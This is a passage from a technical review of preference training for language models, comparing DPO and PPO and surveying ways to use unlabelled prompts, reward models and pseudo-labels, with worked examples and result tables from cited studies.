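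That drift is sometimes useful. Song and colleagues describe a case with three responses, each starting with a probability of one third, where the second response's features are halfway between those of the other two. If people prefer the second to the first, the third is probably better still. If DPO makes the second response $e$ times as likely as the first, the shared features make the third $e$ times as likely as the second, and the probabilities become about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen response becomes less likely because probability moves to the third response, which people would probably prefer.

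According to Ivison and colleagues' summary, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* also reports that DPO did poorly on pairs unlike the starting model's own responses, and that PPO did better on these pairs and on safety and code overall. The experiments gave PPO ground-truth rewards, so they don't compare the pipelines on equal labels. They are more relevant to a team that can check answers automatically, for example by running code against tests.

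### How well the implicit reward judges new responses

Comparing a DPO policy's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model directly tests what each method learns from the same labels. According to Swamy and colleagues, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward is less accurate than the reward model on responses unlike the training data.

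Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from the same checkpoint and the same summarisation pairs, and found that their accuracy differed even on held-out pairs of the familiar kind. An ordinary reward model was the most accurate. A model that had to compute its score from token probabilities was less accurate, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference model, was the least accurate. As the number of new summaries each model chose from grew, the quality of their picks followed the same order. A policy's weakness on unfamiliar responses may therefore be partly a sign that it learned less from the labels.

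Newer models provide similar evidence. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested Gemma 2, Qwen and Llama models on UltraFeedback and a mathematics dataset. Shi and colleagues cite its results as showing that DPO learns a worse reward than an explicit reward model does. Google DeepMind also found that a variant without a reward model was uncompetitive in the online experiments described in a later section.

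These studies measure how well a model judges responses, but a model that judges better doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench against 61.0 for the 13-billion one, yet the PPO policy improved by only 0.6 points. The main evidence from complete chat models trained by both pipelines on equal labels is still Tulu 2, which is several generations old. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

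### When DPO is the better choice

Generating responses is usually the slow part of PPO, and DPO skips it. DPO also needs no value model, the extra network PPO uses to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the compute needed to train with PPO at four to eight times that of the direct methods. PPO also takes more engineering, and Ivison and colleagues found that the strength of its KL penalty needed careful tuning.

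Whether PPO is worth its extra cost depends largely on the price of a label. If DPO needs 1.4 to 3.2 times as many pairs to match PPO, a team with 10,000 pairs can compare that extra cost with the price of another 4,000 to 22,000 pairs. Buying more pairs and using DPO will often be cheaper when an AI judge supplies the labels, but PPO is likely to be better value when each label takes a specialist ten minutes.

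The better choice also depends on the task. PPO's most consistent gains were in coding, and Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to widen on long tasks that need planning. PPO may have no advantage on short outputs. DPO is also safer for a team limited to a small, weak reward model, while having a strong one already favours PPO. The survey recommends PPO when the pairs are limited or biased and DPO when they are varied and of high quality. This advice fits the theory on coverage better than it fits Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback result.

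A team can run DPO before deciding whether to use PPO. It can then train a reward model on the same pairs and check whether the model predicts preferences on held-out pairs more accurately than the policy's implicit reward. If it does, the team can follow Swamy and colleagues by sampling new responses from the DPO policy, ranking them with the reward model and running DPO again. This needs no new labels or reinforcement-learning code, and comparing the policies from the two DPO runs would show whether the reward model helped.

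## Unlabelled prompts with a reward model

With a reward model, a team can train the policy on prompts for which nobody has judged any responses. Extra prompts help the policy handle a wider range of requests, but they can't correct the reward model's mistakes, so how much they help depends on how well the reward model scores responses to them.

### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a prompt in the pool asks for an explanation of the tides for a child. The policy writes four responses, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1. Hou and colleagues subtract the average of the four scores from each score and divide by their standard deviation, which gives about −1.5, −0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. The update then makes the last two responses more likely and the first two less likely.

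Scores of 0.702, 0.706, 0.709 and 0.711 would produce the same four numbers, although differences that small may be noise. The policy would learn nothing from four identical scores. A prompt is therefore useful only if the policy's responses to it differ in quality and the reward model scores the better ones higher.

Sampling more responses per prompt takes more computation but no extra labels. Hou and colleagues tried 1 to 16 responses, and most of the improvement came between 1 and 4. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before PPO to 52.3 with 4 responses per prompt and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 53.5 with 4 and 53.6 with 16. On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, results fell markedly with 16 responses. Hou and colleagues recommend 4 or 8 responses per prompt.

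### Two errors and the data that reduce them

*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) separates error in the reward from error due to training on a limited set of prompts. Let the true reward and the reward model's score both lie between 0 and 1. The reward error $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest difference between the two for any prompt and response. The prompt error $\varepsilon_s$ is the largest difference, for any policy and reward, between the average reward on the training prompts and the average over all prompts users might send.

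These definitions lead to a simple bound. A policy's average score on the training prompts can differ from its true average reward by at most $\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_s$. The policy that training selects may look better than it is by that amount, and the truly best policy may look worse by the same amount. If training finds the highest-scoring policy, and leaving aside the KL penalty, its shortfall from the best policy is at most

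$$2(\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_s).$$

More labelled pairs reduce $\varepsilon_r$, and more unlabelled prompts reduce $\varepsilon_s$. In an invented example with $\varepsilon_r = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon_s = 0.04$, the bound is 0.28. Sampling errors typically halve when the sample quadruples, so four times as many prompts might lower the bound to 0.24. Even with unlimited prompts, the bound would not fall below 0.20, because that part comes from the reward model's error.

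Li and colleagues also describe an error that comes from evaluating a policy on a few responses per prompt instead of all the responses it could generate. DPO uses only the two fixed responses in each pair, but the reward-model pipeline can reduce this error by sampling more responses, again without new labels.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation on contextual bandits, simple simulated problems in which a learner sees a situation (the prompt), chooses one action (the response) and receives a reward. They compared DPO with two versions of the reward-model pipeline, one limited to the prompts in the preference pairs and the other with additional unlabelled prompts. The version with additional prompts produced the best policies, and it still had an advantage when the policy and the reward model used the same features, so that neither could represent more than the other. They tried two,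 five and ten unlabelled prompts for every labelled one, and most of the gain came from the first doubling.

The experiments involved no language. The bound also treats the reward error as a single worst-case number, whereas a real reward model is more accurate on some prompts than on others. If a team adds prompts unlike those in its labelled pairs, a larger share of the policy's training may use responses that the reward model misjudges.

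### Matching the prompts to the task

Ivison and colleagues tested whether unlabelled prompts could improve one chosen skill, using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model as in their comparison of PPO and DPO. They had four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of six datasets. They ran PPO with 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, from a collection of mathematical prompts found in various datasets, or from the training set of GSM8K. (That training set has only about 7,500 problems, so the policy presumably saw each one more than once.)

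The starting model solved 46% of GSM8K's test problems. The best policy, which trained on GSM8K prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, solved 62%, and nobody had to label preferences for those prompts. Most of the 16-point gain did not depend on using GSM8K prompts, because PPO reached 58% with the UltraFeedback reward model of the same size and about 61,000 general UltraFeedback prompts.

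Mathematical prompts helped less when the reward model was weaker. Policies trained with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse when the training prompts came from either mathematical set than when they came from UltraFeedback. The smaller mixture model and the larger UltraFeedback model also had trouble with mathematical prompts. The prompts suited the test but differed too much from the pairs used to train these reward models.

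Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the policy's general ability. They added 20,000 mathematical and 20,000 coding prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts and randomly sampled 60,908 prompts from the combined pool, the same number as before. The table gives average scores across all 11 benchmarks, grouped as before, and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Reward model | Overall, UltraFeedback prompts | Overall, mixed prompts | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts |
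|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| 13B, mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| 70B, mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 | 51.5% | 52.0% |

The overall score fell slightly with every reward model, and even the mathematics results did not improve consistently. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already varied enough. The new prompts also replaced about 40% of the old ones, so the experiment changed the mixture without enlarging the pool. A team building a general assistant should probably match its prompt pool to what users ask. Extra prompts from one field make more sense when the team is targeting that field and the reward model was trained on plenty of preference pairs from it.

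### How many unlabelled prompts to use

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on about 33,000 ranked prompts and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for PPO, a ratio of roughly one to one. They had between 6 and 38 labelled pairs for every PPO prompt. Labellers wrote a fifth of the ranked prompts but none of the PPO prompts. This is only one successful project, and a different ratio might have worked as well.

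Later projects have used much larger pools. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes PPO runs on 1.25 million prompts, none of which had appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Each prompt came with a model-written reference response for the reward model to use. The dataset involved no human annotators, but most of the runs still needed 32 H800 graphics processors for about 48 hours, or roughly 1,500 processor-hours.

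More prompts do not guarantee a better policy. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a million prompts at ByteDance and added five million more, covering mathematics, coding, creative writing and other tasks. PPO on the larger pool gave no improvement. The overall test score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. Hou and colleagues found their plateau with a pool of just over 200,000 prompts.

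None of these experiments establishes a fixed ratio for language models. One or two unlabelled prompts per labelled prompt is a sensible starting point, given InstructGPT's practice and the early gains in Li and colleagues' simulations. A team with labels on 20,000 different prompts would start with 20,000 to 40,000 unlabelled ones. It is better to base the ratio on labelled prompts than on pairs, since one ranking can produce dozens of pairs. The team can also add the labelled prompts to the unlabelled pool without their old responses, as Ivison and colleagues did in their main comparison.

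Adding unlabelled prompts is worthwhile only if a larger pool improves results on held-out prompts. To test this, the team can run PPO on a quarter, a half and all of its unlabelled prompts, using the same reward model each time. If the policies trained on half and all of the prompts perform equally well, collecting more prompts of the same kind is unlikely to help.

### Choosing prompts from a large pool

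Shen and colleagues investigated why their five million prompts had not helped. Their reward model compared each response with a reference and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the two were equally good and a higher score meant that the response was better. For tasks such as mathematics, the reference was a correct answer. For most others, it was the best of several responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, chosen by an ordinary reward model. About 90% of the new prompts led to scores above 0.5, but when people read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that merely inflated the score. These problems were more common and more severe at higher scores.

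Their selection method, Pre-PPO, keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million. Typical scores differ between tasks, so Pre-PPO first normalises them within each field. The scores came from a model with about 25 billion parameters, and the team reused the selection for a larger model with about 150 billion. On a hard set of test prompts, the larger model's score rose from 34.0 with the original prompts to 35.1 with the selected ones added. In tests on the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave clearly worse results than keeping 10%.

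Shen and colleagues also changed the order of training, with coding prompts first, then mathematics, then everything else. This raised the larger model's score further, to 35.4. In a human evaluation of the prompt selection and the new order together, the score rose from 64.4 to 67.6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.01$). The human evaluation did not test the prompt selection on its own.

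Shen and colleagues base this order on an experiment with five responses per prompt. Without a correct answer for comparison, the reward model separated responses whose wording differed greatly but hardly distinguished similar ones. With correct answers or automatic checks, it could also separate responses that differed in only a few words. They think that learning coarse differences first, as in creative writing, makes it harder to train the policy on fine ones later.

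A prompt with a low score is not always useful. The request may be garbled or impossible, or the reward model may have scored it incorrectly. A person should read a few dozen of the selected prompts before a large run.

ByteDance used a different filter for Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team took its prompts from the preference dataset and tried to keep the same distribution, which should limit the problem that Ivison and colleagues found with unfamiliar prompts. Strong internal models wrote several responses to each prompt, and the latest reward model scored them. The team removed a prompt if its highest score was too close to the average. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, it would keep a prompt with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, where the highest is 0.4 above the average, but drop one with scores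 of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, where the gap is 0.05.

Early in training, the Seed1.5-VL team also reduced the share of prompts on which the reward and the KL divergence both rose quickly. The team took the rapid rise as a sign that the task was easy. It could also be an early sign of the score inflation that Shen and colleagues found, and using those prompts less is reasonable in either case.

A team can combine the two filters by sampling four responses to each candidate prompt from its current policy, dropping the prompts whose scores hardly vary, and favouring those with lower scores among the rest. For 50,000 candidates, this requires generating 200,000 responses but no human judgements.

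### When the score rises but quality does not

During over-optimisation, the reward-model score keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving, as judged by people or a gold reward model. Shen and colleagues found that its timing depended on the source of the reward. Test scores began to fall after about 2,100 steps when the reward model was not given correct answers, and after about 2,800 when it was. On tasks with automatic checks, test scores improved throughout.

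The two-error account suggests a way to find the cause. A team can hold out some unlabelled prompts from PPO, sample responses to them from several checkpoints, and have both the reward model and people judge the responses. The results suggest which kind of data is missing.

| Reward-model score on training prompts | Reward-model score on held-out prompts | Human judgement on held-out prompts | Likely cause | What to try |
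|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Improves | No problem yet | Continue training |
| Rises | Flat | Flat | Too few prompts, or too narrow a range | More varied unlabelled prompts |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or worse | Error in the reward | New labelled pairs, a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop |

If the bottom row applies, adding more unlabelled prompts probably won't help, because the policy already gets high scores from the reward model on prompts it wasn't trained on. The most useful new labels would compare the current policy's high-scoring responses with earlier ones, since the reward model overrates the current ones.

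The held-out prompts should cover each major task separately, because an average score could hide a decline on some tasks. Ivison and colleagues found that with longer PPO training, results kept improving on AlpacaEval but got worse on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

### Pseudo-labels for the reward model

Unlabelled prompts can also help train the reward model itself, if an existing model supplies the preferences. These pseudo-labels add no new human judgements, but they can help the reward model generalise from the human judgements it was trained on to the responses that the policy generates. Human-labelled pairs are therefore not quite the only way to reduce the reward error.

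*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) uses only the clearest pair for each prompt. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".

1. Train a base preference model on the labelled pairs.
2. Sample 64 responses from the policy to each unlabelled prompt.
3. Run a tournament with the base model to find the best and worst responses, and treat them as chosen and rejected.
4. Optionally, drop pairs about which the base model is unsure, or whose responses the policy would seldom write.
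5. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of original and pseudo-labelled pairs.

Sixty-four responses form 2,016 possible pairs, and the method selects the one about which the base model is most confident. Suppose the model's preference probabilities are never off by more than $\varepsilon$. With enough samples, the pool should contain a pair on which people would almost all agree, and the base model gives that pair a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The selected pair has a probability at least as high, so the true probability that people agree with its label is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the guarantee is 80%, but with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it is only 50%, no better than chance. The condition on $\varepsilon$ is demanding because a search through 2,016 pairs also tends to pick out pairs on which the base model is overconfident.

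Pace and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and UltraFeedback. They trained the base model on half of the labelled pairs and used only the prompts from the other half. Pseudo-labels raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences by up to about 2.3%. For comparison, they cite an earlier finding that doubling the number of human-labelled pairs adds about 1%. In their own tests, pseudo-labelling the other half helped about as much as using its human labels, or more. Pseudo-labels also led to better responses after PPO, according to AI judges. The gains were larger when the base model was better, which suggests that pseudo-labelling can improve a decent reward model but not fix a poor one. The method also requires generating many responses, since 64 for each of 30,000 prompts comes to 1.92 million.

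He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, took existing response pairs and hid most of the labels. Their model then labelled the pairs with hidden labels. They kept the pairs on which it was at least 80% confident, trained it on these together with the originally labelled pairs, and repeated the process. The threshold matters because a model trained on all of its own predictions would learn nothing new. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

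| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels used at the start | One sixteenth (43,750) | One quarter (175,000) |
| Labelled pairs only | 68.8 | 52.4 |
| After one round of pseudo-labels | 79.0 | 55.3 |
| After two rounds | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| After three rounds | 84.2 | 62.5 |
| All labels | 86.2 | 65.8 |

For Llama, pseudo-labels closed 88% of the performance gap between using one sixteenth of the labels and using all of them. For Gemma, which started with four times as many labels, they closed 76%. Gemma had nearly stopped improving by the third round.

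Gemma also did badly in RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, ending at 35.7%, well below chance. He et al. explain that the ordinary chat category favours long responses and the hard one favours short responses, and that the small model could not do well on both. Its accuracy on Chat Hard was already 36.0% before the first round, so the pseudo-labels did not cause the problem, but they did not fix it. If a model wrongly prefers longer answers with high confidence, a confidence threshold will not filter out those mistakes.

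These results may be better than a real project would achieve. The hidden-label pairs came from datasets built for preference training, so they may contain more clear-cut comparisons than a random pool would. The tests by He and colleagues above also measure how well the models judge pairs, not how good a policy they produce. Liu and colleagues found that 12 million unchecked public pairs did not improve their seed model, which is a reason to test a small batch first.

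A threshold of 80% is also meaningful only if the model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, repeatedly recalibrates the model's confidence using only labelled comparisons. It also restarts the reward model from random values in each round, which should make early mistakes less likely to persist. Its loss weights labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs separately.

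A team can do a simpler version of this check by having people label a few hundred pairs of the policy's responses, keeping those pairs out of training, and comparing the human labels with the pseudo-labels at several levels of confidence. If people agree with only 70% of the labels that the model gives with 90% confidence, the threshold is too low or the model isn't ready to label its own data.

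### Prompts that need no preference labels

Some prompts have answers that a program can check, such as a number in a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests. Reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward, so those prompts need no preference pairs or reward model. Someone still has to supply the correct answers or write the tests, and checking correctness does not measure tone or clarity.

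Choosing among such prompts can also take little compute. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) proposes LIFT, a method that scores each prompt using the opening tokens of the policy's response. The score is the sum of $\log(p_{\text{with}}/p_{\text{without}})$ over those tokens, where $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are the probabilities the policy assigns to the same token with and without the question. A high score means that the question strongly influenced how the response began. LIFT keeps the highest-scoring prompts that fit the budget, and it needs neither correct answers nor full responses.

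*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a second language model to reward responses to open-ended prompts. The reward is higher when the second model assigns the response's wording a higher probability. Gorbett and Shirazi trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model this way on UltraFeedback prompts, without using any of the dataset's preferences. AI judges preferred the trained model to its starting point 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. It won 44.0% against the version of OLMo trained with DPO, which Gorbett and Shirazi call a match, though it is a narrow loss.

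A separate test with a small Qwen model used random weights for the second model. The resulting policy still beat its starting point 55.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best real model. Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning can evidently come from a reward that contains no information about quality, so a team testing a new reward should include a random one for comparison.

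## Unlabelled prompts in direct preference training

Basic DPO can't use a prompt without a preference label. Most workarounds generate responses to the prompt and use a model to label them. The value of the resulting pairs depends on how often that model is right and where it learned its preferences.

Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could itself label responses to unlabelled prompts, but their one relevant experiment gave no sign that DPO needed such prompts. They had the DPO and PPO policies from their Reddit experiment summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summary to a human-written one for 36% of articles, compared with 26% for the PPO policy, which had also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts. But those extra posts were no more similar to news articles than the labelled ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on unlabelled news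 articles would have helped.

### Labels from a reward model or an AI judge

A team can train a reward model on its labelled pairs, use it to rank the policy's responses to new prompts, and run DPO on the ranked pairs. Swamy and colleagues did this in their two-stage experiment.

Rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), also changes which responses go into the pairs. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, explains the reason. As a statistical estimate of the optimal policy, DPO calls for responses drawn from that policy, but in practice they come from the supervised fine-tuned model. Since the optimal policy weights the reference model's responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, a team can imitate it by sampling from the reference model and keeping each response with probability

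$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that scores 0.5 below the best has a 37% chance of staying in, and one that scores 2 below has a 2% chance. RSO draws 64 responses to each prompt, keeps 8 and has the reward model rank them. An automatic judge put it ahead of DPO by 1.1% on one task and 33.1% on another, a range too wide to say much about a third task.

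In iterative DPO, the updated policy generates new responses after each round, the reward model or an AI judge labels them, and training continues. Online DPO does this for every small batch. A team that uses GPT-4 or a similar model as the judge doesn't need its own reward model, but it pays for every judgement. Tang and colleagues found that slightly out-of-date responses did no harm, so a few large rounds may provide much of the benefit of continuous labelling.

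The reward model can be part of the policy network. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) adds an output to the policy that scores each response, and trains that output with the standard reward-model loss alongside the policy's own loss. The scores can then rank responses to unlabelled prompts. For each pair, COPR assigns fixed rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 and trains the policy towards the probabilities that the optimal-policy formula gives for those rewards.

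Zhang and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of human answers from 18 fields, which they split into three groups and trained on in sequence. With every label available, the final policy scored 0.897 out of 1 on an automatic preference model. It scored 0.902 when they hid the labels of one later group and 0.887 when they hid the labels of both. Most of the later labels were evidently unnecessary here. But COPR was re-ranking existing answers, so the experiment did not test its scores on new responses from the policy.

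### Choosing a pair from many samples

Most projects sample several responses to each prompt and use the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works better with more samples. They used UltraFeedback prompts, a public reward model and four Llama and Mistral models. As they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, results on AlpacaEval fluctuated or fell.

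They then drew 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They picked seven of these responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. They built one dataset for each of the 21 possible pairs and trained 84 policies.

The best pair usually had its chosen response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and its rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$. With this pair, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points more than with the usual pair of highest- and lowest-scoring responses. A narrower pair, $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu + \sigma$, reached only 34.6%. None of the 84 policies did worse than its starting model.

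The lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so it probably belongs to a response that the policy would hardly ever write. The earlier argument about off-policy responses implies that the policy gains little from learning to avoid such a response. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest also gave the lowest training loss but not the best policies, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

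For ordinary use, they suggest choosing the highest of all the samples and rejecting the lowest of five random ones. With this method, results improved with more samples, up to a point. The lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it is a rough substitute for $\mu - 2\sigma$. Pace and colleagues' West-of-N deliberately pairs the highest and lowest of all the samples, but it trains a reward model, and the best pair for that may not be the best for training a policy.

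### When DPO only replaces the optimiser

DPO with a reward model's labels needs the same inputs as PPO: labelled pairs, unlabelled prompts, a reference model and fresh responses. If the team trained the reward model on its own pairs, both methods also use the same preference information and have the same optimal policy. The team is then running the reward-model pipeline with DPO as the optimiser, and the benefit of extra prompts is limited in the same way.

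The optimisers still differ in practice. PPO uses the size of each score, while DPO normally uses only which of two scores is higher. PPO also measures the KL penalty on the policy's current responses, which gives it the protection described earlier under Song and colleagues' coverage theorem.

Iterative DPO often weakens the penalty further by using each round's policy as the reference model for the next. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for a fixed reward $r$ and every round reaches its optimum. Each round then multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ again before rescaling, so after $T$ rounds

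$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ have the same target policy as a single round with $\beta = 0.033$. If extra rounds improve a policy, the team should check whether one round with a lower $\beta$ would improve it as much.

The equivalence doesn't hold when the labels come from an outside model, such as GPT-4 or a downloaded reward model, because that model learned preferences from other people's data. Its labels may therefore contain information that the team's own pairs lack, but they may also differ from what the team's users prefer.

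### The policy's implicit reward as the labeller

A policy trained with DPO already has an implicit reward, so it can rank its own responses without another model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, built a method called SPA on this:

1. Train the initial model with DPO on a small set of labelled pairs.
2. Sample two responses from the resulting policy to each new prompt.
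3. Compute how much more likely the policy makes each response than the initial model does, and mark the response with the larger increase as chosen.
4. Run DPO on these pairs, with the current policy as the reference model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new prompts.

Suppose one response is $e^3$ times as likely under the policy as under the initial model, and the other is $e$ times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and 0.1, so the policy's preference for the first response is only 55%, but SPA still marks it as chosen.

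To limit the damage from such guesses, SPA softens the labels with the lowest confidence, treating each as correct with probability $1 - \alpha$ rather than 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the recorded preference a probability of 90%, so training on the pair stops widening the gap in implicit reward at about 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it.

Kim and colleagues started with a Mistral 7B model and 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts whose labels they had removed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.6% before any preference training to 15.4%. They report that this beat training on all 60,000 labelled pairs, and that the implicit reward worked better for labelling than either the external reward model PairRM or the policy prompted to act as a judge.

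SPA has an advantage in the comparison with all 60,000 pairs because it trains on the policy's own responses, while UltraFeedback's pairs come from other models. The result may be due more to on-policy responses than to good labels. UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, although the paper calls them human. One model's consistent preferences may be easier to extend from a small sample than those of many people.

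*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method, DICE, which samples several responses to each prompt and pairs the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, after correcting for length. It also mixes some of the original labelled pairs into each round. DICE raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 percentage points for a model based on Mistral and 9.4 for one based on Llama 3, both already trained with DPO. The prompts came from about 10,000 of the labelled pairs, so the gains show the value of new responses to old prompts, but not whether labels based on implicit rewards remain reliable on new prompts.

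### The policy as a judge in words

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy scores its own responses by following a written instruction. It is then trained with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses. The original work used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the method seems to need a model that large.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, tried the same scoring with Mistral 7B on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Around 80% of the responses scored 4 out of 5. At that rate, two responses to the same prompt would both score 4 at least 64% of the time, so most pairs would have no preferred response.

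They replaced the scoring with a method that needs no judge. They instruct the policy to write a response worth 10 out of 10, which becomes the chosen response, and separately one worth 3, which becomes the rejected response. The training record keeps the original prompt but not these instructions. The lower target rises to 5 in the second round and 9 in the third, so that the two responses in each pair become harder to tell apart. After initial training on ordinary preference data and these rounds, their best model reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The method assumes that the policy can write better and worse responses on request, and nobody checks individual pairs.

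### Pseudo-labels for single responses

Many teams have a large set of prompts with one response each, left over from supervised fine-tuning. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses these without generating new responses. Its method, SSPO, scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy, multiplied by $\beta$. It then finds the score threshold that misclassifies the fewest chosen and rejected responses in the labelled pairs.

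For example, suppose chosen responses score −0.8 on average and rejected ones −1.2, with the same spread around each average. The threshold is then −1.0. An unpaired response scoring −0.9 counts as good and one scoring −1.1 as bad. Training pushes their scores further from the threshold, and SSPO recalculates the threshold as the policy changes.

At first the loss depends almost entirely on the labelled pairs, but the weight then shifts towards the pseudo-labelled responses. The final weight on the pairs equals their share of the data, which is 2.9% with 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses.

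The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 from Lee and colleagues' experiments. The pairs come from UltraFeedback. SSPO also trained on the 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat, a public chat dataset. SSRM is He and colleagues' iterative pseudo-labelling method.

| Method | Mistral 7B, 611 pairs | Mistral 7B, 6,113 pairs | Llama 3 8B, 611 pairs | Llama 3 8B, 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
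| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| KTO | 16.4% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

With Mistral, SSPO trained on 611 pairs beat every other method trained on ten times as many. With Llama 3, SSPO had no advantage at 611 pairs but a clear advantage at 6,113. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, SSPO and SPA both scored 7.7 out of 10 with Mistral and 611 pairs, so the large difference on AlpacaEval may not reflect a general improvement.

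It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the pseudo-labels. In a toy experiment on preferring the shortest of ten words to the longest, Lee and colleagues swapped half of the labels, which left no information about the right preference. SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy with 10 pairs, compared with 57.1% for DPO, so something other than the labels must have helped. In a case study on sewing a button, the trained model's answer adopted the materials list and numbered steps of a similar UltraChat response. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses could have taught it that format too. A team that tries SSPO should compare it with supervised fine-tuning on the same unpaired responses, followed by DPO on the pairs.

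### Pairs that nobody judges

A team can skip labelling by having a stronger and a weaker model each respond to a prompt and always choosing the stronger model's response. Geng and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as the delta learning hypothesis. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the two models come from one family and that the larger one need not be better than the model being trained. The method relies on the difference in quality between the two responses. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, used such pairs together with AI-judged ones and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

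Curci and colleagues point out a flaw in using the same two models for every prompt. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are these two rates, someone who looks only at bullet points, and guesses when both responses are alike, picks the chosen response with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|,$$

or 70% here. More pairs don't reduce this figure, because every pair has the same bias. DPO can therefore lower its loss by learning the larger model's formatting instead of what makes its responses better.

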